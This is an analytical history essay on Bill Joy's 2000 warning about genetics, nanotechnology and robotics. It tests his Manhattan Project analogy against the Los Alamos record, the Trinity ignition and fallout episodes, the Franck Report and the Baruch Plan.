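# Bill Joy's Manhattan Project analogy and the responsibility of scientists

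## Joy's essay and its comparison with the atomic bomb

"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy, appeared in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics could cause human extinction, and that researchers should give up the most dangerous parts of this work before completing them. He based much of his case on history, comparing the technologists of his day with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and concluded that scientists must take personal responsibility for what they make possible.

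Joy was an unlikely author for such a warning. As a graduate student he had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and in 1982 he co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, where he became chief scientist in 1998. Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology* that *Fortune* had called him "The Edison of the Internet". Markoff (2000) observed in a news report on the essay that warnings about unbridled progress had until then come mostly from social critics and from scientists outside the mainstream.

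The essay grew out of a conversation between Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a bar at Lake Tahoe in 1998. Kurzweil was about to publish *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which forecast personal computers with the processing power of a human brain by about 2020. He told the story in a panel discussion, *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002). Critics had faulted his first book for neglecting the dangers of technology, so he discussed them in the new one, and Joy took up the dark scenarios.

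In October 1999 Joy gave a short talk on the subject to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which printed it as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). He mentioned nuclear weapons there only as a contrast. He said they had been easier to control because they often needed large-scale work such as uranium processing, or knowledge and facilities that few people had, whereas small groups could use the new technologies. The expanded version for *Wired* kept this contrast and added the story of the atomic scientists as a comparison.

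### The argument of the essay

Joy used the abbreviation GNR for genetics (meaning genetic engineering), nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He thought the GNR technologies stood apart because their products may copy themselves. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* he contrasted a bomb, which people in a factory have to make and someone else has to set off, with influenza, which uses each infected body to produce more of itself. He feared an engineered plague, tiny machines that would multiply until they destroyed the biosphere, and a robot species that would compete with people for resources. He coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for destruction that needs knowledge but no rare materials or large facilities, and that is on the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

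The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a defence called an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy answered in the essay that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He thought shields against the other GNR technologies would either come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. He gave Walker the simpler reason that a defence has to be perfect, stopping every virus, including those nobody has seen yet.

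Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, shared Joy's fears about self-replication but thought that a working shield already existed. He estimated that computer viruses, which also copy themselves, do much less than a tenth of one per cent as much harm as computers and networks do good. He added that people would respond far more intensely to a replicator that could kill on a large scale. Joy drew the opposite lesson from the same example. Castillo reported in *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects* that Joy spoke at Harvard in May 2000, just after the "I Love You" virus had spread around the world, and said that someone might soon distribute a "self-propagating bomb" as easily.

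Neither man's use of the example settles much. Computer users survive a first attack and repair the damage afterwards, but the victims of a very lethal pathogen could not. Still, Joy asked too much in requiring a perfect defence. Doctors and health officials have contained many epidemics without preventing every infection, and a defence succeeds if it keeps an outbreak well short of catastrophe. His objection is strongest in extreme cases, where a single failure would be irreversible.

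Joy arrived at his remedy, relinquishment, by ruling out the alternatives. It meant deciding not to develop a technology because it is too dangerous, and not to pursue the knowledge that leads to it. Joy called this "the only realistic alternative I see", in a passage Markoff quoted. He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, and he wanted scientists to bind themselves by an oath. If partial shields can work, relinquishment has to be weighed against them on cost and feasibility.

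### The analogy in steps

Joy spread his use of the Manhattan Project over several pages of narrative and quotation. Set out as an argument, it runs like this:

1. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had good motives. They feared that Nazi Germany would build one first.
2. The project gained a momentum of its own, and it continued after Germany's defeat.
3. Most of the scientists thought hard about the consequences too late to affect them. Even the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, began "roughly 15 years too late", in a line of Joy's that Dixon quoted.
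4. A nuclear arms race followed, and such a race is very hard to end once it has begun.
5. People who work on GNR technologies are in a similar position. They mean well, discovery absorbs them, and competition pushes them on.
6. They should therefore think about the consequences, and restrain themselves, earlier than the physicists did.

Historians can check what Joy said about the physicists. His comparison depends on whether the technologists of 2000 were in a similar position. His conclusion also requires that scientists who reflect earlier can change the outcome, which he assumed more than he argued for.

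Joy also wavered about whom he feared. In a Salon interview, *Killjoy* (2000), he said that he was not worried about commercial companies but about the day when "crazy people" could design new diseases and build them on their own computers. He told Walker the same year that a James Bond megalomaniac concerned him less than a normal business venture that led to a disaster nobody had foreseen. The Manhattan Project is a much better guide to the business venture, where the experts doing the work could also decide to stop it. A lone attacker will not stop just because other people have moral objections, so to keep a weapon from him, scientists would have to avoid publishing the relevant knowledge, or avoid discovering it at all. The Manhattan Project is less useful for judging whether that is possible.

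### The differences Joy admitted

Joy never claimed that the two cases match. He named several contrasts in the essay, and for Salon he counted seven:

- the speed of change;
- the amplification that comes with self-replication;
- the irreversibility of a release into the environment;
- commercial instead of military development;
- access for anyone with a powerful enough computer;
- the blurring of machines and life;
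- the difficulty of predicting anything specific.

Joy said that all seven contrasts with the atomic bomb make regulation harder. This concedes more than he seems to have noticed, because his remedy, relinquishment, is itself a very demanding kind of regulation. Most of the contrasts both strengthen his warning and weaken his remedy.

An atomic bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both require large industrial plants. Ideas, Joy wrote, need no mining or refining, and anyone can copy them freely. If he is right, many more people could do great harm, which strengthens his warning. But the lack of a scarce material also removes the easiest thing to control. Parties to an agreement can best verify that the others are keeping it when inspectors have something large to look at. A remedy would have to act on knowledge instead, which is difficult. Joy told Salon that society would have to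 restrict people's actions, the information or the tools. He raised the idea of secret patents, then conceded that they might make matters worse. At Harvard, Castillo reported, he said that Americans might have to amend their Constitution to separate speech from weapons.

The sponsors also differ. The American government alone funded the Manhattan Project and could have closed the secret laboratory at Los Alamos with an order. Companies develop GNR technologies for profit in many places at once, so no single authority can stop the work. The profit motive also outlasts any war, so Joy had reason to expect even more momentum than the physicists met with. Kurzweil argued that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for any company or country, and that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly of the expertise.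 He accepted narrower restraints, such as a rule that nanotechnologists should not build devices able to replicate in a natural environment. In Joy's favor, however, companies have customers, shareholders and regulators, and the public can put pressure on them in ways that nobody could on a secret weapons laboratory.

Joy thought the civil and military uses of nuclear technologies in 1945 were reasonably separable, and that detectable explosions and measurable radioactivity made monitoring easier. He somewhat overstated the separation, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Still, GNR technologies are more thoroughly dual use, because the same research serves both peaceful and destructive ends. This difference matters moderately for the warning, because the danger can grow out of work that nobody regards as weapons research. It is probably the most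 damaging difference for the remedy. An inspector who finds a genetics laboratory cannot easily tell a vaccine project from a weapon project, and a government that closes the laboratory gives up the vaccine. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that their treatments had been cancelled because of a possible misuse. International control, which means placing dangerous activities under an international body instead of leaving them to separate states, has the same problem, because its designers have to specify which activities are dangerous.

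The bomb builders had to pass a large and difficult final test, the Trinity explosion of July 1945, and everyone involved could see it coming. Joy warned that the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication might arrive suddenly, like the news of Dolly, the cloned sheep. This makes the problem more urgent, but it also removes the moment at which a scientist would plainly have to decide, so any restraint must come earlier, when much less is known. Joy's ethics concern foreseeable harm, which is harm that a person in the scientist's position could reasonably have expected, whether or not anyone intended it. He was asking for more foresight from scientists working on the new technologies than the bomb had required, although they were less able to predict the harm. The physicists at Los Alamos knew that they were making a bomb, while Joy himself told Salon that with the new technologies people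 can recognise a situation of great danger but can hardly predict anything in detail.

The absence of a war, by contrast, makes restraint easier to ask for and leaves technologists with less of an excuse. In 1942 a physicist who proposed stopping had to consider the possibility of a German bomb. Joy noted that no such enemy existed in 2000, and that habit, desire, the economic system and the competitive wish to know were driving the work instead. But this difference also weakens the inference that technologists will keep going because the physicists did, since fear of Germany was a good part of what drove the physicists. The advantage for restraint would also disappear if states came to see GNR technologies as strategic assets and began to race for them, which Joy thought was perhaps the greatest risk.

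### Brown and Duguid's reply

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Joy in April 2000. Their article, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), drew on the history of nuclear power instead of the bomb. Futurists of the 1950s had expected small, cheap nuclear plants in every home. Instead, environmentalists, protesters, concerned scientists, worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, regulators and the negotiators of treaties against proliferation together "slowed the nuclear juggernaut to a crawl". Brown and Duguid argued that Joy could see nothing to slow technology down because he looked at it with "tunnel vision" and left society out.

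Brown and Duguid's best current example was genetic engineering. Protests and consumer boycotts had checked the makers of genetically modified crops within about a year, and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version of their reply, reports that Aventis CropScience had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a genetically engineered corn, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with crops the corn had contaminated. Brown and Duguid also pointed out that the public met the atomic bomb all at once, after years of secret work, whereas computers and biotechnology had become familiar over decades. They used this to explain why Joy had to shout to get attention. But the gradual spread of these technologies also gave people time to object, which nobody outside the Manhattan Project had in 1945.

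Brown and Duguid's argument is a fair criticism of Joy's fatalism but a weaker answer to his main fear, because social pressure needs an identifiable target. A nuclear power station has an address, a licence, an owner and neighbours, and the United States had only about a hundred of them in 2001, so a regulator could inspect each one. A seed company has customers who can stop buying from it. A person who builds a pathogen from published knowledge has none of these. Brown and Duguid describe a Caltech physicist, R. M. Langer, who promised household uranium power in 1940 and worried that "eccentrics and criminals" might get hold of the fuel. Politics and protest helped to keep uranium-235 out of private houses, but so did the difficulty of producing it. In Joy's account, knowledge has no such protection. Social pressure also worked much better on nuclear power than on the weapon Joy was writing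 about. While the reactor industry slowed down, the American and Soviet governments went on to build tens of thousands of warheads.

In their longer reply, Brown and Duguid answered part of this objection. They argued that every replicator depends on an environment, which people can organise to change, as they did with sanitation and the reporting of diseases. The great merit of this approach is that it does not require control over knowledge. The argument works well for nanomachines and robots, which in 2001 could copy themselves, if at all, only under carefully controlled conditions. It is less reassuring about an engineered pathogen, whose environment is the human body. Brown and Duguid granted that the release of such an organism would be grave, and held only that it would probably not end humanity.

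In 2000 Brown and Duguid wrote of robots' "inability to learn in any significant way", and thought computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. By 2026 more than a billion people were using AI systems that had learned language through training. In biology, AlphaFold, a program that the company DeepMind had trained on known protein structures, predicted the shapes of many proteins in 2020 about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. Researchers have since used trained models to design new proteins, some of which bound their targets in laboratory tests. This work is close to the merger of computing and genetics that Joy expected, though it has not produced a robot species. Brown and Duguid had mocked futurologists for counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", but they made the opposite mistake of underestimating progress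 in machine learning. They therefore overestimated how long society would have to build the new institutions they called for in 2001.

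## Los Alamos and the Trinity test

Joy told the story of the first atomic bomb in about a dozen paragraphs and based much of his warning on it. He relied on secondary accounts, including the documentary *The Day After Trinity*, and got several details wrong. Some errors are harmless, but others change what a technologist could learn from the story.

### Work after Germany's defeat

Joy found it "striking" that the work continued so naturally after Germany's defeat. By his account, some physicists who thought perhaps they should stop met "shortly after V-E Day", 8 May 1945, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, argued for continuing. Oppenheimer said that the United Nations, soon to form, should know about atomic weapons. Joy found this reason "a bit strange" and thought the work more likely continued because of momentum, since the Trinity test was "nearly at hand".

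Robert Wilson, the physicist who headed the laboratory's research division, called what was almost certainly the same meeting, but he remembered it differently. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he described posting notices for a discussion of the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that Army intelligence would make trouble, but came anyway and dominated the discussion. About twenty people sat in a cold building and asked why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

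Wilson put this between January and April 1945, though he admitted that he found exact dates hard to remember. Oppenheimer's argument supports that dating, because he kept returning to the upcoming San Francisco conference to set up the United Nations, which opened on 25 April, thirteen days before V-E Day. *American Prometheus* (2005), Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, also reports him arguing that the delegates should begin their work knowing about the bomb.

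The earlier date makes Oppenheimer's reason look much less strange. Wilson's group distrusted the military and suspected that the Army would keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it dramatically. Diplomats would then plan the peace without knowing about the bomb, although any other country could build one too. People who thought this way saw finishing the bomb as a step towards controlling it. The earlier date also weakens Joy's explanation, because the test was still nearly three months away when the conference opened.

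But the laboratory missed the deadline on which Oppenheimer's argument depended. The delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before Trinity, and work at Los Alamos did not slow down. His argument can explain why Wilson's group agreed to carry on that winter, but not why the work continued after the signing.

Germany's defeat changed little for the project's sponsors. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) cites minutes from May 1943 in which the committee overseeing the project already favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target. On 27 March 1945 General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, recorded a conversation with the undersecretary of war. They agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". Groves added that flinching from using the bomb would make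 a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. This momentum was more bureaucratic than the kind Joy had in mind.

Washington put direct pressure on the laboratory. In the American Institute of Physics' *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, a 1960 interview transcript, Oppenheimer recalled that "we were always asked to do it as quickly as possible". He mentioned the planned invasion of Japan and the wish to have a result before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. He also recalled one man who had begged, on principle, not to come to Los Alamos, but who came anyway because he was in uniform. That man later succeeded Oppenheimer as director.

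Joy's explanation fits the behavior of individuals much better. An editorial in The New Atlantis (2005) on the scientists who built the bomb quotes the physicist Richard Feynman as saying that you start for a good reason, then work so hard, and with such pleasure, that "you stop thinking, you know, you just stop". Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, asked colleagues why they stayed after the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he says they most often cited scientific curiosity, because they wanted to see whether their predictions would come true. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

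In March 1944, Rotblat heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their own project, he asked to go home, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. His departure shows that a scientist could stop, though the circumstances were more mixed than his admirers sometimes suggest. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's view that the British also pushed Rotblat out. He had kept his Polish nationality, and a diplomatic row over French scientists had given the head of the British mission a reason to remove everyone who was not British. Rotblat's wife was also trapped in Poland.

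His departure had no visible effect on the bomb. Security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons with anyone, so his colleagues could not learn from his example, and he published the story only in 1985. Los Alamos was also just one part of a very large project. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial but only one of many critical components.

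Joy was therefore right that absorption in a problem can outlast the reason for taking it up, and this part of his lesson also applies to a gene laboratory or a software company. But he was wrong to treat it as the main reason the project went on. The government was still at war with Japan and had wanted the bomb for that war since at least 1943. Even if every physicist at Los Alamos had paused to reflect in May 1945, they would have had to defy their employers in wartime to stop work.

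### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Joy wrote that the physicists went ahead with Trinity despite many possible dangers. One was that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, a fear Edward Teller had raised. According to Joy, a revised calculation cut the danger of destroying the world to "a three-in-a-million chance", and Teller said he later ruled out atmospheric ignition entirely.

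Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release a great deal of energy. Because nuclei repel each other electrically, this happens at a significant rate only at temperatures of billions of degrees. If a bomb heated a pocket of air that far, the reaction could heat the surrounding air until it reacted too, and so spread around the planet. The reaction would die out, however, if the pocket lost energy faster than the reaction released it.

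Most of the loss comes from electrons. In air that hot, they break free of their atoms, pick up energy by colliding with the nuclei, and give it off as radiation. Cold air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without heating the next layer. Stars can sustain fusion partly because they are much denser. Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* gives the density at which fusion ignites in stars as 10,000 to 100,000 times that of the atmosphere.

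At a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, later head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1991 interview, printed in full in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015). Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked through the collision of two nitrogen nuclei and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. Emil Konopinski then did a much more careful calculation at Los Alamos, and in 1946 he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a laboratory report.

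They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed, for instance, that nuclei reacted about as readily as their size allowed, and that every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic kind. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at a little over 100 billion degrees the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6.

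No bomb of the time could heat enough air to anywhere near that temperature. The hot region had to be large enough to keep in the particles that the reactions released, which meant a sphere more than fifty metres in radius. To heat that much air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to completely fission more than a thousand tonnes of material. The Trinity device contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Radiation escaping from a large hot region also collides with electrons and carries off still more energy. The three men concluded that this effect "will make a chain reaction in air impossible", in a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

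Inside Science traces Joy's figure of three in a million to an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, fourteen years after the test, after talking to Compton. By her account, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had turned out higher than about three in a million, and the calculation gave slightly less. The figure was thus Compton's limit for an acceptable risk, as Buck reported it. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The calculation that Konopinski and his colleagues wrote up compares energy gained with energy lost and does not produce a probability.

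Bethe spent years disputing the story that the bomb might have ignited the atmosphere. When Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, repeated Buck's figure for the odds in 1975, Bethe replied that she had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He was right about the physics, but he made the wartime knowledge sound a little more certain than it was. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had concluded that further work was "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Physicists also misjudged the bomb's power. Oppenheimer recalled that Bethe had estimated the Trinity yield at about 5,000 tons of TNT, and the actual yield was roughly 20,000. But that difference was far too small to create a risk of igniting the atmosphere.

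The Trinity test is therefore a poor example of scientists plunging ahead. Teller raised the worst case three years before the test, Oppenheimer took it to his superior at once, and Bethe and Konopinski settled it by calculation. That is more or less what Joy wanted researchers to do. He could fairly have complained that a few people settled the question in secret, so nobody outside could check their reasoning. He could also have said that they were lucky to have a well-understood theory that could answer their question, whereas biologists have no comparable theory for predicting how far an engineered virus will spread.

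### Evacuation and fallout

Joy wrote that Oppenheimer was concerned enough about Trinity that he "arranged for a possible evacuation" of southwestern New Mexico. The plan was for fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion throws up and the wind carries away. Joy mentioned the plan right after describing the fear that the test might ignite the atmosphere, which makes it sound like a response to that fear, but evacuating the region would not have protected anyone from a burning atmosphere.

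Groves also had authority over the evacuation plan. He had warned the governor of New Mexico that martial law might be necessary, and the Army kept soldiers and vehicles ready to move people out. Oppenheimer took part in the decision on the day about whether to evacuate. In the 1960 interview with the American Institute of Physics, he said that they left the question open until about half past ten in the morning, some five hours after the explosion, "when we decided it was safe". Joy's mistake about who made the arrangements is small, but it matters because he offered them as evidence of Oppenheimer's private anxiety, and they look more like an Army contingency plan.

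More seriously, Joy never mentioned the fallout itself. Oppenheimer credited Joseph Hirschfelder, a physical chemist working on the effects of the explosion, with foreseeing it. Hirschfelder also explained what could and could not reduce the fallout, and because of him the laboratory was ready to measure it and take some precautions. Oppenheimer remarked that this was a point "for which no one had any responsibility".

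The weather on the night of the test was bad. Oppenheimer worried that a squall would bring the debris straight back down, so he and his colleagues delayed the shot for some hours so that they could see one coming. He was "very anxious not to delay" it to another day, because nobody knew when the weather and an exhausted staff would allow another attempt, and the Potsdam conference was about to open.

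He said in 1960 that radiation levels had risen in some communities to the northeast but had done no damage, though he was in no position to know that. The Army moved nobody out and told the public that an ammunition store had exploded. Families downwind kept drinking rainwater from cisterns and milk from their own animals. In 2020 Elizabeth Cahoon and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout would cause several hundred extra cancers among about 580,000 residents of New Mexico. That number is uncertain and small compared with the number of cancers those people would have had anyway, but in the worst-affected counties the fallout may account for a substantial share of thyroid cancers.

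The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 covered people downwind of the later tests in Nevada but not those downwind of Trinity. Congress added them in July 2025. People who lived in New Mexico for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962, and who later developed one of the listed cancers, can now claim $100,000 if they file by the end of 2027.

This episode would have supported Joy's argument better than the ignition story. A scientist on the project foresaw the harm, but the men in charge took only the precautions that fit the schedule and did not warn the people at risk. Joy may have passed over this harm, which was smaller but did occur, because he was looking for dangers to the whole species.

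### The proposal for a demonstration

Joy wrote that some scientists had suggested demonstrating the bomb instead of dropping it on Japanese cities, "but to no avail". He granted that it would have been very hard for Truman to order a demonstration, with Pearl Harbor fresh in people's minds and an invasion of Japan ahead. But he thought the physicist Freeman Dyson had stated the "overriding truth", that the bomb was dropped because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

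Several people objected in writing, or at least asked for delay. Most of them worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where physicists had achieved the first chain reaction. They had solved their main technical problems by 1944, so they had time to think about the postwar world, which supports Joy's view that pressure of work prevents reflection. Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the project by persuading Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt in March 1945 on the long-term danger to American cities. When Roosevelt died on 12 April, a letter from Einstein asking him to see Szilard lay unopened on his desk. Szilard then took his case to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. According to Byers, Byrnes thought that possession of the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

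On 11 June, seven Chicago scientists, led by James Franck and including Szilard, completed the Franck Report. The report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would cost the United States public support around the world, start an arms race and spoil the chance of an agreement on international control. It recommended that the government first reveal the bomb in an uninhabited area. The scientists were concerned almost entirely with the years after the war, and they were right about the arms race.

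The Franck Report also came too late. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set up an Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy, which agreed on 1 June to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers notes that historians believe Truman made his decision later that day. Compton passed the report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering note that played it down. Four days later the committee's Scientific Panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, wrote, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." The four men could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They also disclaimed any special competence in political and military questions, although they had just recommended an attack.

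Szilard tried once more in July with a petition to Truman, and about seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, which were slow, and Truman never saw it. Szilard seems not to have expected much from it, but he told colleagues that it would matter for a large number of scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record" against using the bombs on moral grounds.

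Oppenheimer later changed some of his views on whether a demonstration would have worked. By 1960 he said that if he had known at the time how divided the Japanese cabinet was, he would have pressed for a much more explicit warning and tried for a negotiated peace. He still thought a desert explosion like Trinity would have been a weak demonstration, since all it visibly destroyed was a tower, and he suggested an evacuated industrial area instead. Szilard came to think that the demonstration had never been the real issue and that the United States should have negotiated. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs were needed to make Japan surrender before the invasion planned for November.

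Dyson's remark is therefore unfair to the Chicago scientists, who had the courage and a good deal of foresight but no way to make anyone listen. Oppenheimer, who had far better access, said of the use of the bomb that "it never was our decision, anyway", and that the Interim Committee had taken the panel's agreement for granted. Truman held the same view. John Mark Hansen, a political scientist, writes in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* that when Oppenheimer told the president he had blood on his hands, Truman reminded him that the decision had been the president's.

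This is a little too generous to Oppenheimer. The panel had been asked for its opinion, and four famous physicists who favoured a demonstration would at least have been harder to ignore than a report from Chicago. The scientists also had more power earlier, when the government still needed their labour. Oppenheimer believed the laboratory might never have solved implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium until it explodes, without free discussion among them. If enough of them had left with Rotblat at the end of 1944, they could probably have delayed the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. They would have had much less effect on the simpler uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, because its design was nearly finished and it needed no test.

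Joy's advice to think earlier is sound, but the Chicago scientists had followed it from 1944 and still lost the argument. They would also have needed to refuse to work, or to have a politician willing to act on what they said.

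## The Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention

For a few months in 1946, the physicists who wanted to control the bomb had influence with the American government. Joy treated the failure of the plan they helped to write as a lost chance to prevent the nuclear arms race, though the plan probably never had much chance of doing so. His example of success was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons in 1969, which was less successful than he suggested.

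### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already urged Winston Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating over its control. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what these years can teach about newer technologies, Bohr thought he had made an impact on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mostly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk.

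In January 1946, after Hiroshima, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and Byrnes, by then secretary of state, needed an American policy to take to it. He asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to chair a committee, which passed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a government electricity and development agency. Oppenheimer supplied the physics and the central idea. In March they finished the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

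The consultants unanimously rejected the first scheme they considered, in which every country would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that it complied. A country that builds a nuclear industry for electricity takes most of the steps that lead to a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions. They would also need to be everywhere, and a single uranium separation plant might need 300 of them to check people as well as instruments. Few able scientists would want a career in policing, and inspectors who did no research of their own might not recognise a new kind of plant. Every government would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

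Their alternative was to take the dangerous work away from national governments. A new Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits and run the mines, refineries, uranium separation plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors or, later, some power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, treated so that nobody could readily use it in a bomb.

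This would make cheating much easier to spot. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a "danger signal", whatever its owners said it was for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says inspectors would be looking for "an operation that should not be going on at all", rather than the misuse of a lawful one. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the system collapsed. If a government seized a plant, the others would have some warning before it could build a bomb.

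The plan had technical weaknesses. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing does not work. Uranium also turned out to be more common than people thought in 1946, and Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that this had made control of the mines unworkable by the 1950s. The consultants had written that if anyone could soon expect to get atomic energy from "clay or iron", protecting the world against its misuse would be "vastly more difficult". Joy described a similar situation for the GNR technologies, which need no rare materials.

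Joy called the plan "a form of relinquishment". It would have ended governments' nuclear weapons work, but it didn't require anyone to give up the knowledge. The Authority was to do its own research on atomic explosives, because only the best-informed body in the field could tell where the danger began. The consultants also expected secrecy about atomic energy to end once the plan was fully in effect. The plan is therefore a poor precedent for Joy's remedy, which was to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

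### Baruch's additions and the Soviet reply

On the day Acheson's committee delivered the report, Truman asked Bernard Baruch to present the American case at the United Nations. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, and he did not want merely to present other people's ideas. After some months of argument he accepted most of the plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his main change was to add enforcement provisions, which the consultants had deliberately left out to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

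Baruch's speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters, so that no great power could protect itself after breaking the agreement. The United States would wait until the system of control was working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

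Baruch also wanted an early survey of the world's uranium. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium deposits and of the state of its research. Baruch was asking it to give these up at the start, while the United States kept its bombs. The complaint was fair, but Baruch had not created the whole problem, because the Acheson-Lilienthal report also left the handover of American bombs until the end.

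Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, the veto would stay, and measures to check compliance would come only afterwards. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making some.

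The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. In October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned his government that it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would work within the Security Council, where he had a veto. The historian David Holloway describes these exchanges in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using papers from Stalin's files. He cautions that they do not show whether Stalin thought an agreement was possible, or even wanted one.

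Baruch forced a vote in the Atomic Energy Commission on 30 December 1946. Ten of its twelve members supported a report containing his proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto kept the plan from taking effect.

### Was there a chance to lose?

Joy took his account of the plan's failure from the writer Richard Rhodes, who claimed that Baruch had doomed it by "burdening" it with conventional sanctions, and that Stalin would "almost certainly" have rejected it anyway. If the second claim is right, the first matters much less. Joy repeated both, then concluded that the world had lost an opportunity to avoid the arms race.

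The evidence for the second claim is strong. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

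Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several sufficient causes. They consider the quarrel over the veto strategically irrelevant, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was war, which the others could threaten or wage whatever the Security Council decided. The deeper problem was that inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the American air force where to bomb. American support was also shallow, since many officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the good uranium to end it soon.

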